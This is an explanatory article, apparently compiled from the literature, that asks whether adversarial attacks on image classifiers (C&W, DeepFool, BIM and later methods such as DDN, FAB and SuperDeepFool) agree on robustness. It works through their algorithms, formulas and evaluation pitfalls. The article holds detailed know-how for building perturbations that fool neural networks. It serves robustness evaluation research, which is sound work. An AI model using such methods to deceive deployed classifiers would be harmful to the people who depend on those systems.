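# Do minimal-perturbation attacks such as C&amp;W, DeepFool and BIM agree on how robust a neural network is?

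## The smallest perturbation as a measure of robustness, and what agreement means

An image classifier takes an image and returns a label, such as "whale" or "the digit 7". Neural networks do this well on ordinary images, but a small, carefully chosen change to the pixels can make a network return a different label even though a person sees no difference. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit this discovery to Szegedy and colleagues. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the change is called an adversarial perturbation. A network is more robust if it takes a larger perturbation to change the label it returns.

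One way to measure a network's robustness on an image is to find the smallest change that alters the network's label and record the size of that change. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers use attack algorithms that search for small successful perturbations. Three well-known ones are C&W (after Carlini and Wagner), DeepFool and the basic iterative method (BIM). Whether their results are interchangeable depends on what they estimate and on what "agree" means, which can be at least three different things.

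### The definition

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the robustness of a classifier k at an image x as

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x).

Here x is the list of the image's pixel values, r is the perturbation (one number to add to each value), k(x) is the label, and ‖r‖ is the perturbation's size. So Δ(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

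Papers vary this definition in two ways that affect comparisons of their numbers. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, require x + r to be a legal image, with every value between 0 and 1. They also require the label to differ from the true one instead of from the network's original prediction, so an image the network already gets wrong has a smallest perturbation of zero.

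We can represent an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The network divides this space into regions, one or more for each label, and the decision boundary is where the regions meet. The smallest perturbation is the shortest step from the point to the boundary.

"Shortest" needs a norm, a rule for measuring length. Suppose an image has only three values and the perturbation is (0.3, −0.4, 0). Its ℓ0 size is 2, the number of values changed. Its ℓ1 size is 0.7, the sum of the changes with signs ignored. Its ℓ2 size is 0.5, the ordinary Euclidean length, and its ℓ∞ size is 0.4, the largest single change. (For colour images Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels, not changed values, in ℓ0, and each pixel has three values.)

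These sizes can differ greatly for the same perturbation. For an image with d values, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, list the inequalities ‖r‖∞ ≤ ‖r‖₂ ≤ ‖r‖₁ ≤ √d‖r‖₂ ≤ d‖r‖∞, each of which is tight. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values. A perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, a common limit in CIFAR-10 experiments, can therefore have an ℓ2 size anywhere between 0.03, if it changes only one value, and 1.74, if it changes all of them by the full amount. Comparing an ℓ2 size from one attack with an ℓ∞ size from another is meaningless without a conversion, and no fixed conversion exists.

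An untargeted attack succeeds when the label changes to anything else, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the network returns one particular wrong label. The definition above is untargeted, but running a targeted attack for every wrong label and keeping the closest result also estimates the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner regard a direct untargeted search as a faster and often less accurate version of this approach. They report the easiest target, a random target and the hardest target separately. Only the easiest-target figure estimates the smallest perturbation, so comparing DeepFool, which is untargeted, with C&W's random-target figure would make C&W look worse than it is.

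### Why an attack can only err upwards

A successful attack finds a perturbation that changes the label of a given image. However the attack found it, this perturbation is at least as large as the smallest one that changes the label, so its size is an upper bound on the smallest perturbation's size. A better search gives a tighter bound.

When two attacks find successful perturbations of different sizes for the same image, in the same norm, the smaller one is the better estimate of the true minimum. If one attack finds a perturbation of 0.5 and the other finds one of 0.8, the true minimum is at most 0.5, and the 0.8 adds no information. Averaging the two would make the estimate worse. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, therefore run two attacks on every image and keep the smaller distance, and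 Scionis and colleagues do the same with a larger pool of attacks.

The argument holds only if both results are valid, meaning that each perturbed image changes the network's label and obeys the same pixel limits. An attack that fails on an image gives no bound and no evidence that the image is safe.

Lower bounds on the smallest perturbation are much harder to get than upper bounds. A single adversarial example establishes an upper bound, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. Establishing a lower bound requires showing that no point closer than some distance is adversarial. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates a lower bound from sampled gradients, which measure how fast the network's output changes with each pixel value. Siedel and colleagues computed it for 500 images at its most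 computationally intensive setting. On an ordinarily trained network, the ℓ2 score exceeded the distance to a known adversarial example for about 15% of images, so it was not a valid lower bound for those images.

The smallest perturbation is rarely computed exactly because the problem is hard. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) points out that the problem is nonconvex, since the constraint in the definition contains the network itself. A search can therefore settle on a point of the boundary that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest overall. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that even deciding whether any successful perturbation exists within a given distance leads to an NP-hard computation for single-layer networks, meaning that no known algorithm stays fast as the problem grows.

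### The linear case, where the distance is exact

For a linear classifier with two classes, the smallest perturbation has a one-line formula. Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value and b is a constant, and let the label depend only on the sign of the score. The boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. Adding a perturbation r to x changes the score by w·r, so r reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x).

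In ℓ2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂. Any r that reaches the boundary therefore has length at least |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. The perturbation r = −f(x)w/‖w‖₂² has exactly that length and reaches the boundary, so the bound is the answer:

smallest ℓ2 perturbation = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

In ℓ∞ the matching inequality is |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖₁‖r‖∞. Equality holds when every value moves by the same amount, each in the direction that pushes the score towards zero. Hence

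smallest ℓ∞ perturbation = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁.

Both are cases of Hölder's inequality, which pairs the norm on the perturbation with a dual norm on the weights. For ℓ1 the dual is ℓ∞, and the smallest perturbation changes only the input value with the largest weight.

Take w = (3, −4) and a score of 10. The ℓ2 distance is 10/5 = 2, from the perturbation (−1.2, 1.6). The ℓ∞ distance is 10/7, about 1.43, and the ℓ1 distance is 10/4 = 2.5. (All of this ignores the limits on pixel values.)

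A network with more than two classes outputs one raw score, or logit, per class. For linear logits, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the distance to each rival class as the gap between the two logits divided by ‖w_rival − w_current‖₂, then take the smallest. The nearest rival need not have the second-highest logit, because a larger gap may close over a shorter distance. DeepFool applies this formula repeatedly to a real network, treating the network as linear around the current point.

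Göpfert and colleagues observe that for a two-class linear classifier, an image's ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances to the decision boundary are fixed multiples of each other, so all three norms rank images in the same order. The ratios are no longer fixed when the boundary is curved. For example, they place points around the parabola x₂ = x₁² that all lie at ℓ2 distance 1 from it but at varying ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances. An ℓ2 attack and an ℓ∞ attack could therefore rank images differently on a deep network and both be exactly right.

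The curvature of the decision boundary also limits what the smallest perturbation can measure. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) compares data points that are equally far from a boundary that curves differently around each. Random noise pushes some of these points across the boundary more often than others, and the smallest perturbation misses this difference because it measures only the worst direction.

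### From single images to a score for the network

A test set yields one distance per image, and these distances can be summarized in several ways. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each perturbation's length by the length of the image and take the mean. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) uses the median, with a distance of zero for images that the network already misclassifies and infinity for images on which the attack fails. The median resists outliers and is the perturbation size at which accuracy falls to 50%, but it becomes infinite if the attack fails on more than half the images.

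Leaving failures out of an average can make the better of two attacks look worse. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports averages over the correctly classified images on which the attack succeeded. Suppose one attack finds perturbations of size 1 on three easy images and fails on two hard ones, while another finds size 1 on the same three and size 5 on the hard two. Their averages over successes are 1.0 and 2.6, although the second attack did at least as well on every image. A smaller perturbation is better on any single image, but a smaller average is better only when the averages cover the same images.

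The robustness curve throws away less. For each perturbation size ε it plots robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still labels correctly under every perturbation up to that size. In terms of distances, this is the share of images whose smallest perturbation exceeds ε. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy and falls; the median is where it crosses 50%, and the area under it is the mean distance if misclassified images count as zero. Since attack estimates are never too small, a curve drawn from them lies on or above the true one. (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, plot the share of failures instead, so their attacks bound the curve from below.)

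Many evaluations report a single point of this curve, which can hide differences between networks. In an example from Siedel and colleagues, two networks both score 0% at the chosen perturbation size, although one resists perturbations almost that large and the other resists none. The curves of two networks can also cross, in which case their ranking depends on the chosen size.

### What "agree" can mean

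Two attacks might agree by finding perturbations of about the same size for each image. They might instead agree on which images are easy or hard to attack on a given network, even if the sizes differ. Or they might agree on which of several networks is most robust, which is usually what someone choosing between defences wants to know.

Attacks can find perturbations of very different sizes on the same network. On one network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports a median ℓ2 perturbation of 1.15 for its own attack and 3.24 for C&W.

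For the order of images, researchers use correlation coefficients. Write aᵢ and bᵢ for the two attacks' estimates on image i, and ā and b̄ for their means. The linear correlation, Pearson's coefficient, is

Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²).

The Pearson correlation is 1 when one attack's estimates are a straight-line function of the other's with positive slope. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to ranks, where each attack's smallest estimate becomes 1, the next becomes 2, and so on. It is 1 whenever both attacks put the images in the same order.

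Five invented images show how little a perfect correlation can guarantee.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Attack D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Rank correlation with A | | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Linear correlation with A | | 1 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Attack B always returns double A's value. Both correlations are therefore 1, but someone who ran only B would think the network twice as robust as A has already shown it to be. Attack C closely matches A except on image 5, where a bad search lowers the linear correlation but leaves the rank correlation unchanged. Attack D is always within 0.1 of A, but it has the lowest rank correlation of the three because A's values for images 2 and 3 are nearly tied.

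Measured rank correlations can be high, at least between related attacks. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) compares BIM with the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that BIM extends, and finds coefficients between 0.87 and 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

An attack can rank the inputs correctly within each network and still rank the networks in the wrong order. Suppose the true median distance is 1.0 for one network and 1.5 for another, and an attack doubles every distance on the first but is exact on the second. Its rank correlation with the true distances is 1 within each network, but its medians are 2.0 for the first and 1.5 for the second, so the less robust network appears more robust.

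An attack's error can differ between networks in this way for known reasons. In gradient masking, a network's gradients are useless to an attack even though small adversarial perturbations exist. Weng and colleagues warn that adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs generated by an attack, can protect against that attack while leaving the network open to others.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such a reversal with two networks for ImageNet photographs. DeepFool gave average perturbations of 0.27% of the image's length for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet, so CaffeNet looked more robust. The fast gradient sign method gave 3.5% and 4.7%, which made GoogLeNet look more robust. DeepFool's figures are more than ten times smaller, and therefore much closer to the true averages, but they are still upper bounds and cannot alone prove which network's true average is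 larger.

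## How C&amp;W, DeepFool and BIM search for the smallest perturbation

C&W, DeepFool and BIM all need full access to the network, because they use its gradients to find which way to move the image. DeepFool uses the gradient to estimate where the decision boundary is and moves the image there. C&W runs a long optimisation that balances the perturbation's size against the attack's success. BIM moves the image to bring the network as close to a mistake as possible, within a size limit that the user sets beforehand.

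A classifier with only two inputs is enough to show why their answers differ. Let its score be

f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4,

and let it return one label where f is negative and another where f is positive. The boundary is then the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4. The starting point is (1, 0.5), which lies inside the ellipse with a score of −2. The gradient of f is (2x₁, 8x₂), or (2, 4) at the start. Unlike pixel values, these inputs have no upper or lower limit.

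### DeepFool

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, takes the shortest step to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats from wherever it lands. With two classes, the step from the point xᵢ is

rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂².

DeepFool computes each step rᵢ with the formula for a linear classifier, using the gradient in place of the weights. It adds the step to the current point to get xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ, and stops as soon as the label changes. The perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

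For the ellipse, ‖∇f‖₂² = 2² + 4² = 20, so the first step is (2/20)·(2, 4) = (0.2, 0.4), with ℓ2 length √0.2 ≈ 0.447. The step lands on (1.2, 0.9), where the score is 1.44 + 3.24 − 4 = 0.68. The score is positive, so DeepFool stops after one step.

The linear approximation predicted a score of zero at that point. The actual score is higher because f gets steeper along the path, which crossed the ellipse earlier, at a distance of 0.353. DeepFool keeps the point it reached without searching back for the crossing.

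When DeepFool starts outside the ellipse, the same curvature makes every step fall short. Starting at (2, 1), where the score is 4, its next three points have scores of 0.68, 0.038 and 0.0001. The points approach the boundary but never cross it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. The extra 2% carries the point across in this run. In the run from (1, 0.5), which had already crossed, it needlessly lengthens the perturbation from 0.447 to 0.456.

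A real network has many classes and therefore many boundaries. Let y be the original label and Z₁, Z₂, … the logits. One iteration then goes as follows:

1. For every rival class k, compute the logit gap gₖ = Zₖ − Z_y at the current point and its gradient vₖ = ∇Zₖ − ∇Z_y.
2. Estimate the distance to each rival's boundary as |gₖ| / ‖vₖ‖₂, and pick the rival with the smallest estimate.
3. Move by (|gₖ| / ‖vₖ‖₂²) vₖ for that rival.
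4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise return to step 1 from the new point.

The chosen rival class can change from one iteration to the next. Step 1 needs a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation on a dataset with a thousand classes. An implementation that saves time by checking only the rivals with the highest logits can miss the nearest boundary.

DeepFool usually uses the ℓ2 norm, but other norms need only a different formula for the step. For ℓ∞, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues move every value by |gₖ| / ‖vₖ‖₁, up or down according to the sign of its entry in vₖ. On the ellipse, this raises both inputs by 2/6 ≈ 0.333, to (1.333, 0.833). The score there is 0.56, so the ℓ∞ version also goes past the boundary in one step.

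DeepFool needs little computation. Its designers found that it changed the label in fewer than three iterations. On a 2015 laptop, it took 110 milliseconds per image on a small MNIST network, while the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than four seconds. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) counts gradient computations, which do not depend on the hardware. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool averaged 14 per image and C&W averaged 90,000.

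DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call it greedy and point out that its two-class version is a form of Newton's method, which finds a point where a function equals zero, but not necessarily the one nearest to the start. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that DeepFool's steps converge to some point on the boundary if the boundary is close enough and the gradient neither changes too fast nor gets near zero. Their proof does not cover the direction of the perturbation.

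The smallest ℓ2 perturbation ends exactly on the boundary and meets it at a right angle, as the shortest path to any smooth surface does. Anyone can check a given perturbation for both properties. DeepFool's perturbation can overshoot the boundary. It can also meet the boundary at a different angle, because each step takes the shortest route from the current point and no step corrects the total towards the shortest route from the original image. In the run from (2, 1), the steps add up to a length of 0.566 before the extra 2%, while the nearest point of the ellipse is 0.558 away.

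Overshooting the boundary is the easier fault to repair. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues took DeepFool's perturbations on a CIFAR-10 network and gradually shrank them. Most images kept the wrong label until the perturbations were about 10% shorter, which shows that the perturbations had gone past the boundary. The extra 2% that DeepFool's designers added explains only a small part of this overshoot.

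A line search fixes this by keeping the direction and finding the shortest length that still changes the label. Adding one reduced DeepFool's ℓ2 perturbation size from 0.19 to 0.16 on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, and from 1.73 to 1.40 on an adversarially trained one. Two papers' DeepFool results for the same network can therefore differ by almost a fifth because only one of them used a line search.

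DeepFool's original definition does not require pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, so its output may not be a valid image. Clipping the values afterwards makes the image valid, but it also changes the perturbation and can undo the change of label.

### C&W

Carlini and Wagner treat the task as an optimisation problem. For a chosen wrong label t, they want the smallest r such that the network labels x + r as t and every value of x + r lies between 0 and 1. A gradient-based optimiser cannot work with the condition on the label, because a label jumps from one class to another and gives no hint of which way to go. So they replace the condition with a loss that changes smoothly almost everywhere:

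L(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ ).

Here x′ is the perturbed image and κ is a margin, normally zero. With κ = 0, the loss is positive while any other class has a higher logit than t, and zero otherwise. For an untargeted attack, the loss becomes max(Z_y − max over i ≠ y of Zᵢ, −κ), which reaches zero when another class's logit matches that of the original label y.

The attack then minimises a sum:

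‖r‖₂² + c · L(x + r).

The first term of the C&W objective keeps the perturbed image close to the original, while the second pushes it over the decision boundary with a strength set by the constant c.

The ellipse shows what c does. Take −f as the logit gap, so that the sum to minimise is r₁² + r₂² + c · max(4 − x₁² − 4x₂², 0). Inside the ellipse, setting the derivatives to zero gives x₁ − 1 = cx₁ and x₂ − 0.5 = 4cx₂, so the minimum lies at

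x₁ = 1/(1 − c), x₂ = 0.5/(1 − 4c).

With c = 0.05 this is the point (1.053, 0.625). The score there is still −1.33, so the attack fails. As c grows, the point moves outwards, and at c ≈ 0.0997 it reaches the ellipse at (1.111, 0.832). The perturbation is then (0.111, 0.332), and its ℓ2 length of 0.350 is the true minimum. The two equations are the standard Lagrange conditions for the nearest point on the ellipse, with c as the multiplier. For any larger c the minimum of the sum stays there, because moving further out would add distance without reducing the loss.

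Any sufficiently large c would work in principle, but a large c misdirects the optimiser early on. Carlini and Wagner explain that its first steps take whatever direction reduces the loss fastest, regardless of the distance, so it can settle on a poor part of the boundary. When they varied c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger.

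C&W therefore looks for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. A binary search raises c after a failure and lowers it after a success. The result with this c was within 5% of the result with the best possible c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

The best c also differs greatly between images. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann et al., 2018) reports that the best values C&W found for individual MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed a higher c than ordinary ones. A search that covers too narrow a range or takes too few steps will therefore affect some images and networks more than others.

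Carlini and Wagner chose a loss built on logits after testing seven candidates. On MNIST, with the easiest target for each image, the logit loss gave an average ℓ2 perturbation of 1.94, compared with 2.46 for cross-entropy, the usual training loss. They attributed the difference to the gradient of cross-entropy, which they measured at about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. If the weight c on the loss is large enough to move the optimiser away from the original image, it is hundreds of thousands of times too large near the adversarial example. The logit loss works better because logits change almost linearly between the two.

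The remaining condition concerns the pixel limits. Instead of optimising the pixel values directly, C&W optimises a new variable w, with

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

The function tanh only takes values between −1 and 1, so every pixel value stays between 0 and 1 whatever the optimiser does to w. Carlini and Wagner compared this with two simpler methods. One clips the values after each step, which disturbs optimisers that use momentum. The other clips inside the loss, where a value far out of range has a gradient of zero and gets stuck. With the logit loss, though, the choice made little difference. The averages were 1.94 with the change of variable, 1.95 with clipping after each step and 2.18 with clipping inside the loss.

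In their tests of these choices, Carlini and Wagner used 20 steps of binary search over c, each with 10,000 iterations of Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step sizes. That makes 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target. DeepFool stops when the label changes, whereas C&W runs all its allotted iterations and returns the closest adversarial example it has found.

In 92% of cases Adam got to within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 of the 10,000 iterations, so most of the iterations only refine the result. Many evaluations run C&W for far fewer than 10,000. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, used 100 for its curves of accuracy against perturbation size, according to its appendix. The formula is the same as Carlini and Wagner's, but an optimiser stopped that early may return a noticeably larger perturbation.

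Three other settings can change C&W's answer:

- **The margin κ.** A positive κ demands that the wrong label win by a clear lead. This pushes the result beyond the boundary, so it no longer estimates the smallest perturbation.
- **Restarts.** Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum. Carlini and Wagner suggest repeating the search from random points around the original image, no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far. More restarts can only improve the best result, at a proportional cost.
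- **Rounding.** Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. C&W's perturbations are small enough for rounding to matter, so Carlini and Wagner round the result and, where needed, repair it by changing one pixel value at a time. Rounding slightly worsens the perturbations. An attack that skips it has a small advantage in any comparison.

Most papers use "C&W" to mean the ℓ2 version, but there are two others. In the ℓ∞ version, Carlini and Wagner penalise every change larger than a limit τ, which starts at 1. Replacing ‖r‖₂² with ‖r‖∞ works badly because only the largest change is penalised, so the optimiser shrinks that one while another grows past it, and goes back and forth between them. Whenever all changes fit under τ, they multiply τ by 0.9 and try again, stopping at the first limit the optimiser cannot meet. These 10% steps are coarse compared with the search in ℓ2.

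The ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it picks the pixel whose change contributed least to the new label and bars it from changing again. It stops when the ℓ2 attack fails using only the remaining pixels. The resulting set is minimal in that the attack could not remove another pixel, but a different, smaller set may exist.

Carlini and Wagner estimated that their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than the iterative signed-gradient attack. The difference hardly matters when attacking a single image, since none of the attacks they tested took more than a few minutes, but it does when evaluating a large test set. Rony and colleagues needed more than 35 hours to run C&W on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

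### BIM

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced BIM, which searches for the perturbation that makes the network's loss as high as possible within a budget ε, rather than for the smallest perturbation. The user chooses ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change.

The method extends the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step:

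x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

Here J is the cross-entropy loss for the true label y, and sign replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. Every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear, no perturbation of ℓ∞ size ε could raise it more. When the loss is curved, the direction that raises it at the original image can stop raising it before the image has moved by ε.

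BIM therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x′ₙ₊₁ = clip( x′ₙ + α · sign(∇J(x′ₙ, y)) ).

The step size is α. The clip function resets any pixel value that is more than ε from its original value or outside the legal range. Kurakin and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 255 and set α = 1. They ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε iterations, which is 10 for ε = 8 and 36 for ε = 32. They chose this number by rule of thumb, so that pixel values could change by the full ε without the experiments requiring too much computation.

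BIM runs for a fixed number of iterations, whether or not the label changes. Kurakin and colleagues stress that it isn't guaranteed to produce a wrong label. Even if the label changes after two steps, BIM keeps raising the loss, so the final perturbation will often use the whole budget when a tenth of it would have been enough.

In the ellipse example, both entries of the gradient stay positive, so each signed step raises x₁ and x₂ by the same amount until they reach (1 + ε, 0.5 + ε). With a budget of ε = 0.5, BIM ends at (1.5, 1). This changes the label, but the perturbation's ℓ∞ size of 0.5 reflects only the choice of budget.

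To estimate the smallest perturbation with BIM, the user has to search over budgets and keep the smallest one that succeeds. On the ellipse, a budget ε succeeds if (1 + ε)² + 4(0.5 + ε)² is at least 4, which simplifies to 5ε² + 6ε − 2 ≥ 0. The smallest budget that satisfies this is 0.272. A binary search between 0 and 1 would succeed at 0.5, fail at 0.25, succeed at 0.375, and so on. After ten tries, the smallest successful budget is 0.2725.

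Carlini and Wagner add such a search and hold the step size at 1/256 of the pixel range for every budget. Dong and colleagues also add one, but they set the step size α to 0.15 times the budget ε and run 20 iterations per budget. Their steps shrink with the budget, and without clipping, 20 of them could move a pixel value up to three times the allowed distance. This leaves room for the attack to change direction along the way.

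With 20 iterations at each of ten budgets, BIM needs 200 gradient computations per image, more than DeepFool and far fewer than a full run of C&W.

Binary search can add its own error because it assumes that if an attack fails at one budget, it fails at every smaller one. This holds for the perturbations themselves, since any that fits in a small budget also fits in a larger one, but BIM follows a different path for each budget and may succeed at 0.02 after failing at 0.03. The search then discards the lower range and reports too large a figure. Kurakin and colleagues saw a related effect on ImageNet, where BIM stopped improving once the budget passed 48 grey levels.

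The step size also limits precision. If a user skips the budget search and stops BIM at the first change of label, steps of 0.1 on the ellipse would give 0.3, because 0.2 is not enough to change the label. Smaller steps bring the answer closer to 0.272 but need more iterations.

BIM was designed for the ℓ∞ norm, but Dong and colleagues note that it extends to ℓ2. The ℓ2 version of the fast gradient sign method replaces the signs of the gradient with the gradient divided by its ℓ2 length, and BIM can repeat this step under an ℓ2 limit. Reported ℓ2 distances for "BIM" may come from this version or from measuring the ℓ2 length of perturbations that BIM built for ℓ∞, and the two can give quite different numbers.

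### Where the gaps on the ellipse come from

The table gives each perturbation of the starting point (1, 0.5) in both norms.

| Method | Perturbation | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, first step | (0.200, 0.400) | 0.447 | 0.400 |
| DeepFool, with the extra 2% | (0.204, 0.408) | 0.456 | 0.408 |
| DeepFool, with a line search | (0.158, 0.315) | 0.353 | 0.315 |
| ℓ∞ DeepFool, first step | (0.333, 0.333) | 0.471 | 0.333 |
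| True ℓ2 minimum, which C&W should approach | (0.111, 0.332) | 0.350 | 0.332 |
| BIM with an exact search over budgets | (0.272, 0.272) | 0.384 | 0.272 |

DeepFool's first step is 28% longer than the true ℓ2 minimum, nearly all because it lands beyond the boundary. A line search shortens the step from 0.447 to 0.353, and only the remaining excess of 0.003 is due to the direction. DeepFool follows the starting gradient, whose x₂ component is twice its x₁ component. The shortest path meets the ellipse at a right angle, where the ratio is about three to one. The wrong direction adds little length because the ellipse bends gently over this distance, but it would add more if the boundary bent more sharply.

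BIM's 0.272 is the exact ℓ∞ minimum, because among all points within a given ℓ∞ distance of the start, the score is highest at the corner where both inputs have risen by the full amount. The ℓ2 minimum has a larger ℓ∞ size, 0.332. Measured in ℓ2, BIM's perturbation is 0.384, about 10% above the minimum, and this gap comes from the choice of norm rather than a poor search. BIM moves x₁ as far as x₂, although x₂ supplies 69% of the rise in the score. ℓ∞ counts only the largest change, so moving x₁ as far as x₂ doesn't make the perturbation any larger. In ℓ2 every change adds to the length, so the smallest perturbation concentrates on x₂.

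Of the three methods' own figures, 0.447, 0.350 and 0.272, only the first two are therefore comparable, since BIM's is an ℓ∞ size.

The example favours C&W because it has a single smooth boundary and no other region nearby, so an optimiser run for many steps has little chance of getting stuck. On a real network, C&W is not guaranteed to reach the minimum either.

### What later attacks changed

Later researchers kept the goal of the smallest perturbation and tried to reach C&W's precision at something closer to DeepFool's cost.

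DDN (decoupled direction and norm) does not use the constant c. Rony and colleagues keep the perturbation at a set ℓ2 length and let the gradient change only its direction. If the current image is adversarial, the length is multiplied by 1 − γ for the next step, and if not, by 1 + γ. The attack returns the smallest perturbation that succeeded. Near the boundary, successes and failures alternate, and each pair multiplies the length by 1 − γ², a reduction of 0.25% when γ = 0.05, so the search becomes finer. DDN took less than 10 minutes on the 1,000 ImageNet photographs that took C&W over 35 hours.

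FMN, the "fast minimum-norm" attack, extends DDN to norms other than ℓ2. It finishes with a binary search for the boundary, so it does not stop beyond it as DeepFool tends to. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues added their own line search to FMN, its results did not change.

The fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack builds on DeepFool's geometric method of using gradients to approximate the boundary near the current point and projecting onto that approximation. Unlike DeepFool, it keeps reducing the perturbation while staying close to the boundary, and it ends with its own search for the point where the input crosses the boundary. It needs no constant to balance the size of the perturbation against the success of the attack. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* gives versions for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

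SuperDeepFool corrects the direction of DeepFool's perturbation. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the gradient at the point DeepFool reached, projects the whole perturbation onto that gradient, and adds the result to the original image. If the new point is no longer adversarial, it repeats the process. It ends with a line search. On the ellipse, the gradient at (1.2, 0.9) is (2.4, 7.2), and projecting (0.2, 0.4) onto it gives (0.14, 0.42). This perturbation has the same three-to-one ratio as the shortest path, and the line search then cuts its length to 0.350, the true minimum to three decimals. On the CIFAR-10 network where DeepFool averaged 14 gradient computations, SuperDeepFool averaged 25, while DDN, FAB and FMN each used 100.

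## The view that the attacks measure the same thing

C&W, DeepFool and BIM search in different ways, but a network's decision boundary is the same for all three. If an image lies close to the boundary, a small perturbation changes its label and any competent search should find one, whereas no such perturbation exists for an image far away. On this view, the attacks differ mainly in how much they overestimate the distance to the boundary, and someone who wants to know which images are fragile can run whichever attack needs the least compute.

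Researchers often take the size of one attack's perturbation as the distance to the decision boundary. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* to study how the distance changes during training. After each pass through the training data, they ran DeepFool on 1,000 randomly chosen images. The average distance jumped after the first pass and then declined. The decline would be real even if DeepFool overestimated the distance by 20% throughout training. The finding would be wrong only if DeepFool's error shrank as training went on.

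The other reason to want one attack to be enough is computing time. For *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues used 1,810 hours of GPU time to run three attacks, including C&W, on 25 networks.

### Why the estimates should rise and fall together

If a network behaves almost linearly between an image and the nearest part of the decision boundary, DeepFool's first step is nearly exact, and C&W converges to the same point given enough iterations. BIM gives a different number because it measures distance in ℓ∞ rather than ℓ2, but the linear formulas let us convert between them. The ℓ2 distance divided by the ℓ∞ distance is ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂, where v is the gradient of the logit gap to the nearest rival class.

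For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, that ratio can lie anywhere between 1 and 55. If the entries of v were independent draws from a normal distribution centered at zero, the ratio would be close to √(2 × 3072/π), or about 44, for almost every image, and an ℓ2 attack and an ℓ∞ attack would rank the images in nearly the same order. But real gradients concentrate on some parts of a picture, and by different amounts in different pictures, so the ratio varies and the two rankings differ more.

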